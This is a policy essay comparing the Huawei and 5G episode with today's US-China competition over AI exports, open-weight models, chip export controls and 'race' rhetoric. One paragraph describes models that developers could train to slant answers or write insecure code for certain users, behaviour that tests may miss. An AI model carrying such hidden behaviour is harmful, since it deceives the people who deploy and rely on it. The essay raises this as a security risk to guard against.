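Chinese and European companies share the lead in equipment. Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia together held 77.4% of the market in 2024, up 2.3 percentage points in a year, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights of Ericsson's Mobility Report* (2025). ZTE and Samsung were the only others with more than 1%. Huawei remained the largest supplier, and the United States still has no major supplier. Selling equipment brings jobs and influence, but it is much less profitable than the software and internet services in which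 American companies lead.

It is harder to judge who won on patents and standards. 5G follows a single worldwide standard, which companies negotiate in a body called 3GPP, so no country could impose its own version. Counts of declared patents usually put Huawei first. But companies decide for themselves which patents to declare, and for most of them no one independently checks whether the standard requires them. A company may therefore rank high because it declares generously. Qualcomm, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung also own patents that phone makers have to license. Huawei's patents bring it royalties and bargaining power, but not control over how others use 5G.

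### New services and revenue

The largest promised gains were in industry: automated factories, connected farms, remote medicine and cities full of sensors. Most of these uses need a "standalone" network, which connects 5G antennas to a 5G core instead of the operator's 4G one. This allows "slicing", in which the operator reserves part of the network for one customer and guarantees its performance. A factory that controls machines by radio might pay for this guarantee.

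By June 2026, about 390 operators had launched 5G, but only just over 90 had standalone networks, according to TelecomTV's *Ericsson Mobility Report*. TelecomLead reports that Ericsson counted 84 commercial network slicing services worldwide, up from 65 the previous November. The number of these services is growing quickly but is very small for a technology with billions of users.

China has gone furthest in putting private 5G networks into factories, mines and ports, but it was ahead in connected machines before 5G existed. Deloitte found that two Chinese operators had 273 million connected devices at the end of 2017, while the two American operators that published figures had 53 million. The number of installations is also a poor measure of how much money they save.

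5G has mainly let networks carry more data, and it handled 48% of mobile traffic at the end of 2025. It also lets operators sell home broadband without laying cable, and about 70% of the companies that offer wireless home broadband now do so over 5G. Wheeler had predicted in 2019 that 5G would first be used for extra capacity, mainly for video. Ericsson now hopes that AI will create new demand, but a company release carried by The Bubble's *Ericsson Mobility Report November 2026* (2026) describes the effect on traffic so far as small.

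Operators' revenue has grown only slowly in most large markets since 5G launched. The history of 4G made this likely. Deloitte recalled that operators had expected 4G to bring them business from smart cities, manufacturing and health care, much the same list the industry later gave for 5G. Those hopes remained "largely unfulfilled", and American operators' revenue per user fell by about 15% between 2012 and 2016. Competition had led operators to pass the gains on to customers. By Recon's figures, the average price of an unlimited plan fell from $114 a month in 2010 to $65 in 2019. A network can therefore be useful even when its revenue is weak, but the country or company that pays for it may not be the one that benefits.

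### Did China win?

Some writers on AI now say simply that America lost the 5G race, and there is a reasonable case for this. China built far more base stations, and Huawei is still the largest supplier after years of American pressure. Market share also matters for security, even when profits are thin. But the United States had lost its big equipment makers well before 5G, so it cannot have lost that industry in the race of 2018 to 2020. European companies hold much of the rest of the market.

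Wheeler thought "race" was the wrong description. He believed networks matter mainly for the applications people build on them, and that American companies had come to dominate applications without being first to deploy. Google's Android ran on 75% of the world's mobile devices in 2019 and Apple's iOS on 23%. He compared talk of a "5G gap" to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, which turned out not to exist. He wanted the government to set measurable goals for spectrum and cybersecurity instead. Wheeler was not a neutral observer, since the Trump administration had reversed several of his policies at the FCC.

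Wheeler's account fits the evidence better than the idea of a race does, but he overstates what it proves. A country need not be first, but a long delay could still be harmful. Wheeler also expected 5G to produce "transformational secondary effects" comparable to what the iPhone did for 3G, and nothing on that scale has appeared. China leads in building networks, but the race has so far not turned out as predicted, mainly because no large new market in 5G applications has emerged for any country to win.

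That could still change, and several forecasts are not yet due. BCG (2021), in another study for CTIA, predicted that 5G would add about $1.5 trillion to US GDP and create 4.5 million American jobs this decade. IHS Markit's figures are for 2035, although KPMG mistakenly gave the date as 2025. About two-thirds of the $13.1 trillion depends on huge numbers of connected devices and on services that cannot tolerate failure, such as remote surgery or automated transport. These uses have developed the most slowly. It may also be hard to tell by 2035 what 5G contributed, because operators are already preparing to launch its successor, 6G, in 2030 (Baburajan, 2026, in *Ericsson Mobility Report*).

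## What people conclude about AI, and whether it follows

People who apply the Huawei episode to AI focus mainly on how Huawei won its customers and why it was so hard to dislodge, and they draw lessons about what the United States should sell, ban or withhold. Few of them consider how valuable 5G turned out to be.

### Arriving early and cheap

Many people who draw lessons from the Huawei case conclude that a supplier who gets in early at a low price is hard to remove. In *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the Senate in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, predicted that the "fastest first mover" would win the contest to spread AI abroad. He based this on telecommunications, where subsidised Huawei equipment had become the backbone of many countries' networks. He expected a country that standardised on a Chinese AI platform to stay with it.

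Michael Kratsios, who by then directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, traced the American AI Exports Program to the same experience. During the first Trump administration, he had spent much of his time asking foreign ministers to replace Huawei's equipment. He recalled in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that Western equipment was better, but "they still didn't want to buy it" because the United States had no attractive package to offer. The programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is an attempt to provide one. Companies offer chips, cloud services, models and applications together, and government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank help foreign buyers pay, much as Chinese state banks did for Huawei's customers.

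Others see the danger mainly in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *America Lost the 5G Race*, by Carnegie Mellon University researchers Krejsa, Costello and Benich (2026), argues that "good enough, cheap enough" Chinese equipment beat better Western products in poorer countries. It says free models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could do the same. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, former Commerce Department official Emily Weinstein warned in June 2026 of a "Huawei model on steroids", meaning that poorer countries might come to rely on cheap Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

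Telecommunications history supports the point about price better than the point about speed. By Smith's own account, Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia were in the market before Huawei, and Huawei overtook them. That should worry the United States, which has the early lead in AI, but it gives little reason to think that moving fast will protect that lead. Microsoft also had a stake in the argument, because it was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries and wanted Washington to drop its caps on chip shipments to many of them.

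A more basic objection is that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, whereas an AI chip will run almost anyone's model, as AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out. Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they released in 2024 on American hardware. American chips abroad may therefore help Chinese models spread, particularly since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the export order, has conceded that the United States could subsidise foreign data centres that end up running Chinese models.

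The same separation limits what China gains by giving models away. A Western company that runs Alibaba's model on Nvidia chips pays Alibaba nothing and buys no Huawei equipment. It can also switch models far more easily than a mobile operator can replace its base stations.

| Product | What switching involves | Evidence on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Base stations | Replacing equipment on masts across a country while the network keeps running | Britain allowed seven years and expected its restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion |
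| AI chips | Buying new hardware and rewriting software that depends on the old maker's tools | Some leading AI companies have done it, at considerable effort |
| Cloud services | Moving data and rebuilding applications that use the provider's own tools | Varies with how many of those tools the customer has adopted |
| Open-weight models | Downloading another model, then repeating the tests and any custom training | Usually the easiest of these changes |

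Chips are the most disputed case. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades developing CUDA, the software used to program its chips, and code written for CUDA has to be adapted to run on other chips. But Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* notes that Anthropic moved most of its computing to other chips and that Google trains its Gemini models on its own. These companies employ some of the best engineers in the field, and a government ministry would find the change harder. Still, a data centre can install a new supplier's chips next to the old ones, whereas 5G operators had a strong reason to stay with their 4G supplier.

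Kratsios worries most about government services, because ministries will feed tax and health records into the models they adopt. That would make switching more expensive, although the government would still own the records and could use them to customise another model. Lock-in is therefore more likely to come from cloud platforms and applications than from chips or downloaded models. If so, the export programme would do better to sell services that American companies keep running, as Ball now recommends. As of December 2025, most announced deals were plain hardware sales.

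The biggest difference from 5G, as Kratsios himself said, is that this time there is an American product to sell. Egypt is an early test. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 of its Ascend AI chips. The State Department began to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Within weeks Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). Egypt could still buy from Huawei as well, but this time American diplomats had an alternative to offer, and they had nothing comparable during the 5G campaign.

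### Excluding Chinese suppliers

OpenAI applied the security case against Huawei to DeepSeek in March 2025, in a submission to the White House by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025). He wrote that, "as with Huawei", building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models was risky because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them. Chinese law could also force DeepSeek to hand over its users' data. Lehane asked Washington to coordinate global bans on Huawei's AI chips, and suggested that data centres in friendly countries should have to exclude Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks.

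Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, called OpenAI's case against DeepSeek protectionism and a repeat of the arguments against Huawei and TikTok. His main objection was that OpenAI had confused DeepSeek's app, which runs from China, with its model, which anyone can download. He also denied that the Chinese state subsidises DeepSeek or controls its use, and wrote that no major breach of US national security attributed to China had relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment.

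When someone types a question into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to the company's servers, where Chinese authorities can demand it. A company that downloads the model runs it on its own computers, so no data has to leave the company, and DeepSeek cannot alter that copy or switch it off. Huawei, by contrast, kept access to its base stations through software updates.

Even without any connection to China, a model could still give slanted answers or write insecure code in particular situations if its developer had trained it to. Krejsa and colleagues cite findings that Chinese models write worse code for users who appear to belong to politically marginalised groups. This does not prove intent, but the harm would be the same if the behaviour were unintended, and greater if the model could run commands or write software for a power grid.

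Someone who downloads an AI model can be sure of having the exact file that will run, whereas Britain's inspectors rarely had that assurance about the software in Huawei's equipment. They can also test the model for as long as they like. But the file is harder to read than source code because it consists of billions of numbers that no one can interpret as a programmer interprets code, and tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

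The Huawei precedent supports keeping DeepSeek's app out of government offices and being cautious about any Chinese model in critical infrastructure, which was the narrowest part of the warning from OpenAI's Lehane. It does not support a general ban on downloaded models. A data centre that Huawei builds and maintains is much closer to the 5G case than a downloaded model is, because the supplier stays involved. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since it sells access to models that compete with DeepSeek's free ones.

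### Whether buyers can trust American supply

Part of the case against Huawei was that no country should depend on a supplier that a foreign government could turn against it. Buyers can raise the same objection to American AI. Smith told the Senate that countries would use it only if they had confidence in "sustained and uninterrupted access".

In June 2026 the US government gave other countries reason to doubt their access to American AI by putting export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios reported that Daniel Remler, a former State Department technology adviser, described the industry as "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. It also reported that Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected more countries to seek control over their own AI and to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. The European Union responded by stressing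 digital sovereignty. Open-weight models have an advantage here because no government can easily take them back once they are downloaded.

These predictions came soon after the decision, and the evidence since is mixed. Egypt's announcement came three months later. But in September Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei chips for a $494 million state AI project, despite American opposition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). It had not announced a supplier, according to Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026). Both cases concern chips, so they provide little evidence about whether the controls on Anthropic reduced demand for American models. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios it was "too early to tell" what the controls would mean for the spread of American technology.

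Meanwhile, the State Department was expanding Pax Silica, its effort to build an American-led bloc for AI and chip supply. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, announced in June that 35 countries had signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity. Pax Silica closely resembles the Clean Network, for which the State Department also collected signatures to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. In both cases, the number of signatures is a poor guide to what countries buy. The Emirati official, who was in Washington partly for the Pax Silica event, described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy". But Pax Silica has more to offer than the Clean Network did, because the United States and its partners make the leading AI chips.

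Krejsa and colleagues think American diplomats lost sympathy over 5G when they began to sound like salesmen and pressed countries to choose a bloc. They recommend helping open models from allied countries succeed, including those from the French company Mistral. Helberg takes nearly the opposite view and has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". His position seems unwise so soon after Washington restricted access to some of the best American models. Many of the governments he needs to persuade want a second source of supply for the same reason Washington once gave them for avoiding Huawei.

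### Cutting off chips

The 2020 chip rule hurt Huawei badly without crippling it, so people on both sides of the argument over AI chips can cite it. Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it also restricts the machines needed to make them. The case for these controls rests on how far behind Huawei remains. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Based on the two chipmakers' published plans, he expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027.

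McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, then multiplied the power of each chip by the number produced. Even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, about 40% of the number he projected for Nvidia, it would supply only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia. He concluded that Huawei could not close the gap by making more of its weaker chips.

Nobody outside Huawei knew exactly how many chips it was making. McGuire collected estimates for 2025 that ranged from 200,000, from the US Commerce Department, to 400,000, from people familiar with Huawei's plans. AI Frontiers gave 805,000 in the same month. Part of the difference may come from what people count, because a factory can produce many more dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, than Huawei can turn into finished products. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000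 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the specialised memory that Washington had restricted the year before. McGuire's argument holds despite the uncertainty, since his most generous scenario assumed 800,000 chips for 2025.

Opponents say that the controls create the rival they are meant to prevent. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which would sell the chips, agrees. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the company had previously been allowed to sell there. Just Security doubts that such sales would keep China dependent, because Beijing has a well-funded plan to replace American chips whether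 or not it can buy them.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling chips to China sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines limits how many of them it can serve. The main evidence that Huawei is constrained comes from the restrictions on machines and memory, and Kratsios, who favours exports, called the restrictions on machines among the most effective steps the first Trump administration took. One can therefore accept that the chip ban encouraged a competitor and still think the controls as a whole have held China back.

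Events in 2026 fit this reading fairly well. Analysts expected Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, to dominate China's AI server market (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a single data centre, a large order given that McGuire's middle projection was one million Huawei chips for all of 2026. But Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand and raised the 950DT's price by 60%, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Leading Chinese developers still used domestic chips more for running models than for training them.

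Huawei has also moved faster than McGuire expected. He thought the Ascend 960 would be its first chip to beat the H200 and would arrive at the end of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the version for training models will now come three quarters early, although Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand. The controls have probably given the United States more time, but it is harder to say how much.

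The shortage has also limited Huawei's chip exports, which diplomacy was supposed to do. Sacks wrote in late 2025 that China was exporting Huawei chips to poorer countries, but AI Frontiers found no such exports, and as of August 2026 no one had confirmed a completed sale. Huawei's offer to Egypt was equivalent to only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, by Stan's account. The offer does suggest that Huawei will set aside a small supply for foreign customers before it has met demand at home, perhaps because a first sale would help it win others.

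### Talk of a race

Sceptics instead conclude from 5G that claims about a race can go well beyond the evidence. Transformer, an AI policy publication, makes a similar complaint about AI without relying on 5G. It describes how American companies have cited competition with China when asking for military contracts, lighter regulation and public money. OpenAI's March 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead.

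People have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Many in the Biden administration believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to deny China chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that such AI was close and defined victory as market share, so they wanted to sell more. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. "Winning" could mean at least three things, and there was similar confusion over what it meant to lead in 5G.

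An interested party can still be right, and Transformer has connections too. It discloses that its main funder also supported CSET and the RAND Corporation, two research organisations whose ideas helped shape the chip controls. The official Chinese documents it cites are good evidence of Beijing's stated priorities but weaker evidence of what Chinese companies or the military intend. Several Chinese AI companies do say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence, though they spend far less on it than American ones.

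The disappointing returns from 5G are a poor reason to expect the same of AI, because the two technologies differ in what they can do. Most of the promised industrial uses of 5G have been slow to appear, while AI already writes software and does a great deal of other skilled work. More than 400 million people were using ChatGPT by March 2025, according to Lehane, and Huawei could raise its prices so sharply because customers wanted more computing power than it could supply.

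The 5G precedent gives reason to doubt that the country that builds AI infrastructure first will keep most of the gains, since users everywhere can benefit from a good model, especially a free one. But the precedent is limited because AI companies expect their models to speed up AI research, whereas nobody expected a 5G network to design its successor. If faster research gave the leading country a growing advantage, being first would matter far more than it did for 5G.
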